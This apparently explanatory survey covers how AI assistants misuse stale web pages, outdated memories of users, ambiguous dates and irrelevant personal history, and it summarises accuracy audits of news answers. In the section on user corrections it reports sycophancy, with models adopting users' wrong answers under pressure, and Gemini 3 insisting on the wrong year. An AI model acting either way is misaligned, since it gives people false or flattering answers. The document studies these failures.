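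| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6 points | 18 points | 42 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4 points | 30 points | 28 points |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 12 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 14 points | 94 points | 100 points |

Dates alone had little effect, but an explicit end date let the two large models switch answers almost perfectly. The smaller models improved much less.

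The two tasks differ in more than wording, though. Given advice from 2018 and a current date of 2024, a model must have learned in training that the advice changed in, say, 2022. With the end date in the prompt, it only has to compare 2022 with 2024 and choose the other answer if the old advice has expired. So the large models can apply an end date when someone supplies it, but this doesn't show that they can detect when an undated rule has expired.

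The researchers also looked inside the two large models to check that the current date was driving the answer. They took two prompts that differed only in the current date and copied the numbers the model had computed for that date from one prompt into the other. This moved the model's preference toward the answer that suited the copied date, by about as much as changing the date in the text would have. Copying the numbers for the document's own date had almost no effect.

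The researchers made the swap at the first layer, where it is nearly the same as changing the text, so the match with retyping is less surprising than it sounds. Following the effect through later layers was more informative. Attention heads carried much of the early effect to the point where the model produces its answer, and the same heads contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to judgments about whether a number exceeded a limit. The models seem to process "Has this expired?" like other comparisons. This part of the study used 20 cases per model, all of which the model already handled correctly.

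Recognizing that a document may be old did not reliably stop a model from using it. When asked to label the medical documents, the smaller Llama labeled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones. When a separate prompt instructed it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions it had originally answered correctly.

### Last winter's hours

Suppose the search for the Minneapolis pharmacy's Saturday hours returns a directory page from January 2026, before the pharmacy changed its closing time from 8 p.m. to 6 p.m. in September. The context includes both the page's date and today's date, but neither shows that the hours have changed. This is close to the version of the experiment in which dates had little effect, and the assistant will most likely answer, "Yes, it's open until 8 p.m."

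If the page had included the line "These hours apply until August 31, 2026", a large model would probably have identified the hours as expired, but it still wouldn't have the new ones. The models in the experiment had two answers to choose from, whereas the pharmacy's assistant would have to search again or tell the user that it had found only expired hours.

Memory also helps less here than it did with medical advice, because a model is unlikely to have learned the Saturday hours of one branch. The directory page therefore has no correct answer to replace, so the error wouldn't count as poisoning under the researchers' definition, even though the user would still go to a closed shop.

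It would also be a mistake to reject everything from last winter, because a page's age alone doesn't determine whether it applies. If a garden center posts "Winter hours: 10 to 4" in November 2025 and keeps the same schedule each year, the page is wrong in July and right again in December.

### When sources disagree

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases in which a model has more than one answer available. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out an earlier classification with three kinds:

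- A document contradicts what the model learned in training.
- Two documents in the context contradict each other.
- The model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it answers differently when someone rewords the question.

A model is more likely to follow a document that contradicts it when it is less certain of the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined prompts that draw on both the model's own answer and a conflicting document. Llama followed the document about 85% of the time for the facts it was least certain of, and about 54% for those it was most certain of. All five models tested showed the same tendency. A model would be among the least certain about facts like a branch's opening hours, so a stale page would have the most influence on its answer there.

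An outdated page can mislead an assistant even when it has also found the current one. Ouyang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 one passage with the right answer and two irrelevant ones for each question. It answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly. When they replaced one of the irrelevant passages with an outdated one, it got 81% right and 14% wrong. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 89% right to 67%.

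Those models had the current date, the date of each document and an instruction to prefer the newest information, but their accuracy still depended heavily on the order of the passages. With just the current and the outdated passage, the larger Llama got 90% right when the newer one came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, did better when the newer passage came second, getting 70% right compared with 42% when it came first. If the models had relied on the dates, the order should have mattered much less.

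The models often gave confident wrong answers when a search found only outdated passages, and were more likely to express uncertainty when it found nothing useful. Outdated results can therefore be worse than none, because they can lead a model to give a false answer when it would otherwise have abstained.

### How far should a model follow a document?

A model that gives too little weight to documents cannot learn about anything that happened after its training. Gemini 3 mistook real news from 2026 for satire, and ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, apparently without searching. A model that accepts every document avoids this problem but repeats the documents' mistakes.

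The figures from Ahmed and colleagues give a rough idea of where the balance lies. The smaller Qwen got 51 of the 87 medical questions right by itself. With the instruction to follow the document, it got 86 right when the document was up to date. When the document was outdated, it kept only 12 of its 51 correct answers. If *p* is the share of retrieved documents that are up to date, and an outdated document never rescues a wrong answer, the expected number of correct answers is

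12 + 74*p*

This is more than 51 only when *p* is above about 53%. So a weak model does better by following documents even if almost half of them are out of date.

The requirement is much stricter for GPT-5.5, which kept 9 of its 83 correct medical answers. Assuming it took the same 87 questions and would get all of them right with up-to-date documents, following documents improves its score only when at least 95% of the documents are current. A better model has more correct answers to lose by following bad documents.

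These break-even points are for questions about recent changes in official advice, with a wrong answer counted as no worse than an abstention. The model would rarely get the pharmacy's hours right without a directory, so even a poor one would increase the number of correct answers. If wrong answers count as worse than abstentions, though, the directory also has to be reliable enough to make answering better than abstaining.

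Ideally a model would judge each document separately. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, have the model give its own answer and the document's answer, then identify the claim on which they disagree before choosing between them. On conflicts created by swapping names, accuracy was 88.0% with this method and 79.3% when the model was only instructed to watch for conflicts. On logical contradictions, the figures were 83.2% and 75.4%. The method should help most when the model has a good answer of its own, so it is less promising for local opening hours.

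Another idea is to adjust the model internally. Earlier researchers found a single direction in a model's internal numbers that can be adjusted to make the model follow either the context or its memory. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish whether an unaltered model uses that direction to choose. *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that attention heads favoring the context can start to favor memory when the conflict changes slightly, so intervening on individual heads may not be reliable either. Even a reliable adjustment would only change how much the model follows documents in general, which wouldn't help it tell current documents from old ones.

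### Ranking by date

A developer can also try to keep stale documents out of the context. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that considers both how well a document matches the question and how new it is:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

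The test covered law and medicine with two models, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen. For each question, the collection held one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the rule reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ranking by similarity alone. In law, Qwen's poisoning rate fell from 64% to 54%. The rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons, although in this test it seems to include questions the models would have got wrong without any document.

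When the documents had no dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to about 1 point worse. When the dates were wrong, the rule never picked the up-to-date document. That matters on the web, where a directory may put today's date on a page without checking the hours listed there.

The rule would also work poorly for the pharmacy because it uses only the year. Suppose the directory page from January 2026 has a similarity of 0.8 and the pharmacy's own page from September 2026 has 0.7. Both get a recency of 1, so the directory page ranks first, by 0.90 to 0.85. If the directory page were from 2025, the oldest year in the collection, it would score 0.40 and rank second. Using full dates would help with the January 2026 page, provided the dates are accurate.

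Favoring new pages can also push accurate ones out of the top results, since a page may go unedited for years simply because it is still correct. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine discount older material, the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current page also fell, from 87% to 70%.

One way to limit this loss is to let different kinds of fact age at different rates. *Chronofy* (2026) gives each piece of evidence a validity of

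*q* × e^(−β*t*)

where *q* is its initial quality, *t* is its age, and β sets how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date. Suppose a developer sets β at 1 per year for opening hours and 0.05 per year for street addresses. If the quality of an 11-month-old directory page is 1, its hours have a validity of 0.40 and its address one of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would use the address and discard the hours.

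*Chronofy* also limits the confidence of an answer to the validity of its weakest piece of evidence. That would stop an assistant from treating an old closing time as certain just because the address was still correct. But the formula lowers validity gradually, while real hours change on a particular day. A page posted on December 23 with special Christmas hours may be useless four days later, and another shop's hours may stay correct for ten years. The developer has to guess β, and no single value fits every shop.

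### End dates, replacements and live data

The results with explicit end dates suggest storing each fact with the period in which it applies. This is practical for holiday hours, seasonal timetables, sale prices and application deadlines, because the publisher usually knows when they end. A transit company could supply "valid December 14 to March 28" as a separate field, and ordinary code, rather than the model, could remove the timetable on March 29.

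Nobody knows in advance when ordinary opening hours will change, so the database can instead mark the old entry as replaced when a new one arrives. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a system that stores each fact in three parts, such as "this branch", "closes on Saturdays at" and "8 p.m." When a newer entry gives 6 p.m., a fixed rule retires the old value without a language model. In Yadav's tests, ordinary retrieval supplied the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time when the assistant had to answer, and the new system almost never did.

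Yadav is presenting his own company's product, so independent tests would be useful. The method also depends on the new hours reaching the database and on the software recognizing that both entries describe the same branch. If nobody records the pharmacy's new hours, there is no contradiction to trigger the rule.

A live database, such as a booking system or a transit company's feed, can return the information the business is using at that moment, though the assistant may need to check again later, as with the theater seat. In VOYGR's tests, Gemini with access to Google Maps had the lowest rate of serious errors, at 1.6%, compared with 12% for Perplexity with web search. Serious errors were places that did not exist, had closed for good or were in the wrong location.

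The comparison probably makes Gemini look better than it is. VOYGR used Gemini as the judge and checked the answers against Google Search and Google Maps, so it could easily have missed an error in Google's own data. VOYGR also has a commercial interest in showing that assistants need better information about places.

An assistant with access to live data may still fail to check the relevant fact. When VOYGR asked for help booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had permanently closed, all seven setups gave booking advice, including those with search. The request implied that the restaurant was open. A developer can guard against this error by having the software check a business's status before every booking.

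Many small shops have no live source, or have one that the owner updates only occasionally. The assistant can then at least give the date of what it found, as in "A directory page from January lists Saturday hours until 8 p.m."

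## What the assistant assumes about the user

A current timetable is no help if it belongs to a branch in a city the user has left. An assistant needs information about the user as well as about the world, and this can go wrong in three ways:

- The information is missing, as when a user writes "03/04/2026" without saying which number is the month.
- The information is wrong or out of date, such as a former home city.
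- The information is correct but distorts an answer that has nothing to do with the user.

Distortion is the least obvious of these. Suppose a user's saved chats mention a grandfather who came home from the war in 1946. The user asks when the Second World War ended, and the assistant answers "1946". Everything it remembered about the user is true, so neither asking a clarifying question nor updating its memory would have prevented the error.

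### Three ambiguous requests

The requests below are invented, and each comes from a user in Minneapolis.

| Request | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| On December 5, 2026: "My nine-month guarantee began on 03/04/2026. Is it still valid?" | March 4. It ended yesterday. | April 3. It runs until January 3. |
| On Wednesday, December 16: "Is the bank open next Friday?" | December 18. Yes. | December 25. No, it's Christmas. |
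| At 6:40 p.m. on Saturday, December 5: "Remind me at 9 tomorrow." | 9 a.m. on Sunday in Minneapolis | 9 a.m. on Monday UTC, which is 3 a.m. in Minneapolis |

If the software uses a server's UTC clock, on which it is already Sunday, it takes "tomorrow" to mean Monday and sends the reminder 18 hours late. The user might also have meant 9 p.m., which the software can't determine from any clock.

Numeric dates are ambiguous whenever the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 days in an ordinary year, or 36%. Other dates in the same text can help, since "12/31/03" can only be month first. *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* describes older software that looks for such a date and otherwise assumes the day comes first. The user's country is a weaker clue, because an American in London may still write the month first.

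Even experts can't always say which reading of a phrase like "this spring" is right. In *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025), a Llama model was tested on turning such phrases into dates. About 2% of its answers were marked wrong although they were as reasonable as the answer key. Spring could start on March 1 or at the equinox on March 20, and for a user in Sydney it starts in September.

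A test can hide this problem if it accepts either reading, as the one by Bhatia and colleagues does. A model that silently picks one reading gets full marks, even though some of its users would get the wrong date.

### What assistants know about place and time

ChatGPT has been able to use a device's location since late March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026). The feature is off by default, and phone users can choose to share only an approximate location. ChatGPT can still have a rough idea of where someone is, because it collects a general location from the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), according to an OpenAI help page quoted in Willison's *ChatGPT Search*.

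DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai service passes questions to other companies' models, along with today's date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units. DuckDuckGo guesses the user's part of the world from the IP address and shares the city only if the user allows it.

Developers who build on a model can supply the user's location. OpenAI's search tool has optional fields for city, region, country and time zone, and so does Anthropic's, according to Spring's *Record Class AnthropicWebSearchTool.UserLocation*. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, the developer who had left the location blank was told that the result was expected behavior and that the application is usually best placed to decide what location to provide. That is reasonable, but when the field is empty, the model should treat the country as unknown.

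A location can also be wrong or unsuitable:

- A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another server. If that server is in London, a user in Minneapolis appears to be in London. Proton, which sells a VPN, points out that ChatGPT can also get location information from other sources. If the IP address suggests London and the browser's time zone is Chicago's, software can detect the conflict and ask.
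- A traveler's phone may report the right place for the wrong purpose. Suppose the user from Minneapolis is visiting London in December and says, "Add my dentist appointment, Friday at 9 a.m." An assistant that uses London time saves it as 3 a.m. in Minneapolis, where the dentist is.

In the dentist's case, a time-zone library would convert the wrong time perfectly.

### Asking or assuming

Models rarely ask users for missing information. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 short questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable interpretation. One of these was when *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018, which has different answers in the United States and Britain. Nearly every reply contained an answer. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but they did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

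When Su and Cardie instead asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity but don't show it. However, many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't tell them from clear ones.

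Adding relevant Wikipedia passages improved the answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. Similarly, an assistant that searches for "the pharmacy near me" and finds a page with opening hours could answer without asking where the user is, even if the page is about a branch in another city. Su and Cardie tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so newer ones may ask more often.

More recent evidence comes from research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time or place from questions and sorted the agents' responses into three groups:

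- "Ask": the agent requests the missing detail.
- "Assume": it states an assumption and continues.
- "Unaware": it continues without mentioning that anything is missing.

"Unaware" was the most common category for all three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. When the time or place was missing, the reports met users' needs less well, but their citations supported the claims about as well as when it was given. The reports accurately answered a different question from the one the user meant, so a user who checked the sources would find nothing wrong.

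Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than "Unaware" ones in three of the four comparisons. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because the agents chose when to state one and, as Wen and colleagues suggest, may have done so mainly when the missing detail was hardest to guess. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption when answering a short question, which is that the user can correct it at once.

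### A city the user has left

Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I live in Seattle," and months later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The user then asks for a pharmacy that is open late, and the assistant recommends one in Seattle, about three hours from Portland by car. The pharmacy's hours are correct, and nothing about the times looks odd because the two cities share a time zone.

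The Seattle and Portland messages come from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, who built 400 such cases. In each one, a later message implies that an earlier fact no longer holds but never says so. They tested every case with three questions, which for the move might be:

- "Does the user still live in Seattle?"
- "Since I live in Seattle, which pharmacy should I use?"
- "Where can I fill a prescription tonight?"

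The first three columns of figures cover cases like the move, where both messages concern the same fact. The last column also includes harder cases, where a change in one fact undermines another.

| System | Notices that the fact is old | Rejects a question that assumes it | Uses the new fact unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 31.3% |
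| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 15.7% |
| CUPMEM | 91% | 78% | 32% | 68.0% |

Gemini nearly always noticed the move when asked about it directly, but usually went along with a question that assumed the user still lived in the old city. The scores for rejecting such questions are a little harsh, because a user who writes "since I live in Seattle" after the message about Portland may have moved back. Still, a good reply would mention the conflict.

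Some of the harder cases are also debatable. In one, a user used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user has moved, but a more cautious interpretation might be that the user is on vacation.

Better search through the saved facts would not solve the problem. A memory program called LightMem found the new information for about 78% of the direct questions but still got most of them wrong. When the new information first arrived, LightMem often had the old entry in view, yet it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so both the old and new cities stayed in memory.

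When new information comes in, CUPMEM, the researchers' own system, labels each affected entry as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. It also checks related entries, since a move, for example, changes a commute. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was much better at rejecting old assumptions than at using the new fact unprompted, and Gemini without any memory program did better than CUPMEM at the latter.

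Deleting too eagerly causes the opposite error. *MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) describes programs that treat compatible facts as contradictions, such as rejecting a liking for burgers because the user already likes pizza. A program that allows only one city per person would be wrong about a user who spends weekdays in Chicago and weekends in Minneapolis. Summaries can also drop important details, such as "on weekdays". In the paper's tests, using a stronger model or fetching more memories helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

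A simpler measure is to date each entry. The prompt in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) gives the date and the people involved for every remembered fact, and one version tells the model to use the most recent value when two conflict. Dating can help only if the newer value was recorded. If the user never mentioned moving to Portland, "lives in Seattle" is still the most recent entry.

The assistant may have a better source than its memory, such as the device's location. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests whether agents use such a source. In one case, the agent has a memory of a meeting in Room A, while a booking tool correctly lists Room B. The tool is always right in this half of the test, so an agent that does worse with the memory than without it must be relying on the memory too much.

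An assistant can accept a new fact about the user and still keep using the old one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found replies that looked mostly correct but still reflected outdated information about the user. For example, a reply might pick a pharmacy in Portland, where the user now lives, but give directions from their old address in Seattle.

### True memories and false answers

Most saved facts are irrelevant to most questions, and models are poor at ignoring them. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) showed models a request and one of the user's preferences, then asked whether the preference should affect the reply. When the preference should have been ignored, people answered correctly 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and a small Qwen model 6%. The researchers conclude that more capable models do worse, though the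 smallest model had the lowest score in this test.

An irrelevant preference usually just makes a reply annoying, as when someone who likes music with a strong beat asks for help falling asleep and gets fast tracks. A memory that changes a factual answer is more serious. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench*, a stored memory about the user supports the popular belief that Albert Einstein came up with a saying about insanity, and this affects the assistant's answer about who said it.

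Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call such errors personalization-induced hallucinations. Their definition has two conditions:

- Without the user's history, the model answers correctly.
- With the user's history, the same model answers the same question incorrectly.

If a model gives 1946 as the year World War II ended, its assumptions about the user caused the error only if it would have output 1945 for a user it had no information about. Otherwise, the model may lack the correct date.

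PFQABench, a benchmark built to measure the effect, has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half of the questions require knowing the user's history, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The histories come from an existing test of long-term memory, and the factual questions come from collections of questions that require combining several facts.

Sun and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Adding the user's history shifts the numbers that the model computes at each layer. They argue that this shift lies partly along the direction that represents the fact, and so pushes the model away from the correct answer. If the shift were at right angles to that direction, the history could change the style of the answer without affecting its truth.

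As evidence, they compared the numbers for replies written with and without the history. The two sets were less similar when the history had led to a wrong answer. But "1946" and "1945" are different replies, so their numbers should differ whatever caused the error. The result is consistent with the proposed mechanism but is only weak evidence for it.

Their remedy, which adjusts the model as it answers, first finds the layer where the history most affects the probability of the correct answer. A small classifier then uses that layer to estimate the risk that the history will do harm. The hard version removes the shift completely when the risk is high. The soft version nudges the model toward or away from its usual state on factual questions, depending on the risk. The mixed version nudges when the risk is low and removes the shift when it is high.

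The figures below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a written profile of each user.

| Version | Personal questions right | Factual questions right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized model | 47.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% | 34.6% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% | 60.8% |

Across three models and four ways of adding the history, factual accuracy was 9–40% before the change and 58–85% with the mixed version. The benchmark deliberately combines factual questions with user histories that could mislead the model, so these figures don't measure how often personalization makes an answer wrong in ordinary use.

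Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the history's effect, since the soft version barely helped. The classifier may also just be telling factual questions from personal ones rather than detecting harm, because its training examples were factual questions that the history had spoiled and personal questions that needed it. A developer who can't alter a model's internals could try the same idea by leaving saved memories out of the context for purely factual questions.

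Sun and colleagues also simulated learning by having a larger model teach small Llama models, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, using 100 questions that the small models couldn't answer alone. Learners taught by personalized models were 10.5% less accurate on average than those taught by ordinary ones, and the mixed remedy recovered 7.0%. The size of the effect on people is unknown, because a person might notice that "1946" sounds wrong, or might accept a familiar assistant's answers more readily than a small model does.

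### When the user says the answer is wrong

A user's correction shows what the user believes, which may or may not be true. An assistant can give up a correct date because the user objects. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. An assistant can also keep insisting on a false date, as Gemini 3 did when it refused to accept what year it was.

Current models rarely adopt a user's wrong answer about a well-known fact, even under pressure. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions and then pushed a particular answer three times, using repetition, bad arguments or emotional appeals. With reasoning turned off, the models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer on 1.3% of simple factual questions.

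The models gave in much more often when the user's claim was hard to check. On logic puzzles, they adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue disproved it and 48.0% of the time when disproving it took 12 or 16 clues. Mostly, they gave in when they didn't know the right answer. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time if they couldn't. Two of the models, tested again with maximum reasoning, never gave in on any puzzle or equation.

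By analogy, a model should easily defend 1969 as the year of the first moon landing. It may accept a user's wrong answer for the date 10,000 days before May 4, 2025, unless it does the calculation. A single pharmacy's hours are even harder to defend, because the model can't check them by reasoning. The study's closest equivalents to those hours are quantities that nobody has measured. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted the user's figure for these quantities, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 35.6% of conversations.

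Clever arguments made no difference. When users simply repeated their answer, models adopted it 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than when users made bad arguments or appealed to emotion. Most models that gave in did so after the first push. Yang and colleagues tested the models without system prompts or search tools, so finished products may behave differently.

Giving in is sometimes right, of course. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. If *a* is the model's original accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, the objection changes its accuracy by

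(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

An objection raises a model's accuracy only when its initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters got 66.0% right at first. With room for a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its errors and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers, so its break-even point was 76% and the objection raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. When Lee cut the replies short, the model corrected only 12.3% of its errors, and its accuracy fell slightly.

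By the same formula, doubting every answer is a bad policy for easy facts. If a model gets 99% of famous dates right and corrects 43% of its errors, doubting improves its accuracy only if it abandons fewer than about one in 230 of its right answers.

Multiple choice also makes corrections easier. A model that drops one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one, but a model that drops a wrong birthday still has 364 dates to choose from. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used questions without options and found that objections alone almost never repaired an error. For 81 wrong answers that a small Qwen model had already repeated once, the results were:

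- Asking again, up to the fifth turn, repaired two.
- Starting a new chat repaired none.
- Offering the option to abstain repaired none, though the model did abstain on 94% of them. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been getting right.
- Telling the model the correct answer repaired 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

The models also changed many right answers to wrong ones when told a plausible wrong answer, often just copying what the user had written. So if an assistant replies, "You're right, it closes at 6," its agreement may add nothing to what the user already believed.

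Retrieved sentences that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of the persistent errors. Sentences that didn't contain it repaired few, and in one case they overturned 70% of the answers that had been right. A related page about the pharmacy is therefore not enough unless it gives the Saturday hours.

Lee and Tran tested mostly small models. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) measured both kinds of failure in larger models. It found that GPT-5 was mostly neither too compliant nor too stubborn, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave in easily. With little reasoning, though, GPT-5 stuck to the same wrong answer in 47.5% of trials on one question.

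How much a correction should count depends on who is in a position to know:

| Correction | What should settle it |
|---|---|
| "I live in Portland now." | The user's word |
| "I'm at the door, and the sign says 6." | The user's word, unless the user has the wrong branch |
| "The war ended in 1946." | A reliable reference |
| "December 5 is a Friday." | A calendar program |

Repeating a claim about a fact, date or time adds no evidence for it. If the assistant can't check a disputed fact, it can give both versions and say where each came from.

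### Questions, effort and privacy

An assistant that asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome. Suppose 1,000 customers of an American shop write "03/04/2026", and 950 of them mean March 4. Asking everyone which date they meant would prevent 50 errors, but 950 people would have to answer a needless question. If the assistant instead includes the date it assumed in its reply, as in "your guarantee, which began on March 4, has expired", the other 50 customers have a chance to spot the mistake. Asking makes more sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket for "next Friday".

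The assistant can't rely on users to supply details unprompted. As *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, a British customer is unlikely to explain that the day comes first in a date.

Collecting the information automatically means the assistant asks fewer questions, but it reduces the user's privacy. PPC Land's *ChatGPT quietly rolled out location sharing* explains that a precise location in ChatGPT can mean an exact address. According to The Keyword, ChatGPT deletes the precise location after each reply, but the names of places it recommended stay in the chat history. A list of nearby coffee shops, for example, can reveal the user's neighborhood almost as well as an address.

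An assistant can answer many questions without knowing the user's exact location. It needs only a time zone to set a reminder for 9 tomorrow, and only a city to identify a local holiday. To find "the pharmacy near me", it needs something close to an address, but the user can type a street name or postal code instead of sharing their location all day.

Using less of a user's saved history can help both privacy and accuracy. When Sun and colleagues gave personalized models a larger share of each user's history, the models answered fewer factual questions correctly.

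## How often assistants in public use get facts and dates wrong

Researchers design some tests to cause errors, for example by giving a model misleading user histories or outdated medical advice. These tests show which errors can happen, but their high error rates don't measure how often assistants make mistakes when people ask everyday questions in an app.

### Why a test score is not an everyday error rate

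When Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini on SimpleQA without a search tool, it got about three-quarters of the questions wrong. Google's AI Overviews, which draw on search results, got about 9% of the same questions wrong in February 2026. Part of that gap comes from the different models, but Google found that Gemini 3, the model behind the Overviews, was wrong 28% of the time when it worked alone, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. A model tested alone can therefore have an error rate several times higher than that of the product that uses it.

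Test questions also differ from the ones people ask assistants. AA-Omniscience leaves out many easy questions, while people ask plenty that every model can answer. But people also ask about things like a particular pharmacy's Saturday hours, which tests usually leave out because someone would have to keep the answer key up to date. The everyday error rate could therefore be lower or higher than the error rate on a test.

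Auditors test the products themselves, which is closer to everyday use. But they choose the questions, so each audit's error rate applies only to the subject it covers.

### News answers in 18 countries

The broadest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

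| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy of facts or quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 20% figure covers factual errors, but it also includes altered quotations. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%. Gemini had a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

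The EBU lists outdated information among the most common problems but gives no separate percentage for it. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died on April 21 and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot answered a question about Portugal's elections with the 2024 results instead of those from May 2025. It also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

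Answers about simple, stable facts had fewer significant issues. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that kept changing as the news developed.

The grading depended on the judgment of journalists whose employers compete with assistants for readers. The results also varied between broadcasters. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports accuracy problems in 29% of answers in the German broadcaster's own part of the study. Asking for one broadcaster's material may also have led the assistants to use older pages than they otherwise would have.

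The BBC had run a similar test with answers from December 2024. In the BBC's samples, the share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% in the first round to 25% in the second. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the first round used paid versions of some products. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the international study in 2026.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots with false claims from the news. NewsGuard found that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, when 35% of the answers were wrong. Its prompts are deliberately misleading, so the 35% does not apply to ordinary questions.

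### Same-day news in 2026

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested how well six chatbots kept up with the day's news. Between February 9 and 22, 2026, researchers asked them 2,100 questions about details such as figures, places and times in that day's BBC reports from six regional services. Each question had five possible answers.

The chatbots got 1,497 of 12,600 answers wrong, or about 12%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% right. Accuracy in Hindi averaged 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services.

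Multiple choice makes the task easier, because a model can recognize a correct answer it would not have produced. On one day the researchers also let the chatbots answer freely, and accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points. If the drop were the same on other days, about 28% of free answers would be wrong.

Some apparent errors are disagreements between sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but a chatbot found an industry website that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The paper also mentions a BBC figure of "about six million viewers" where a careful calculation gives 4.95 million.

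The researchers then altered one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions to give each a false premise. Four leading models had scored 88% to 96% on the normal questions. With false premises, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the false premise in 80% of cases but gave the right answer in only 55%. The test used only 100 questions per model, all written to mislead, so it doesn't measure how often users meet such errors. But people do misremember dates and names, and well-formed test questions don't include those mistakes.

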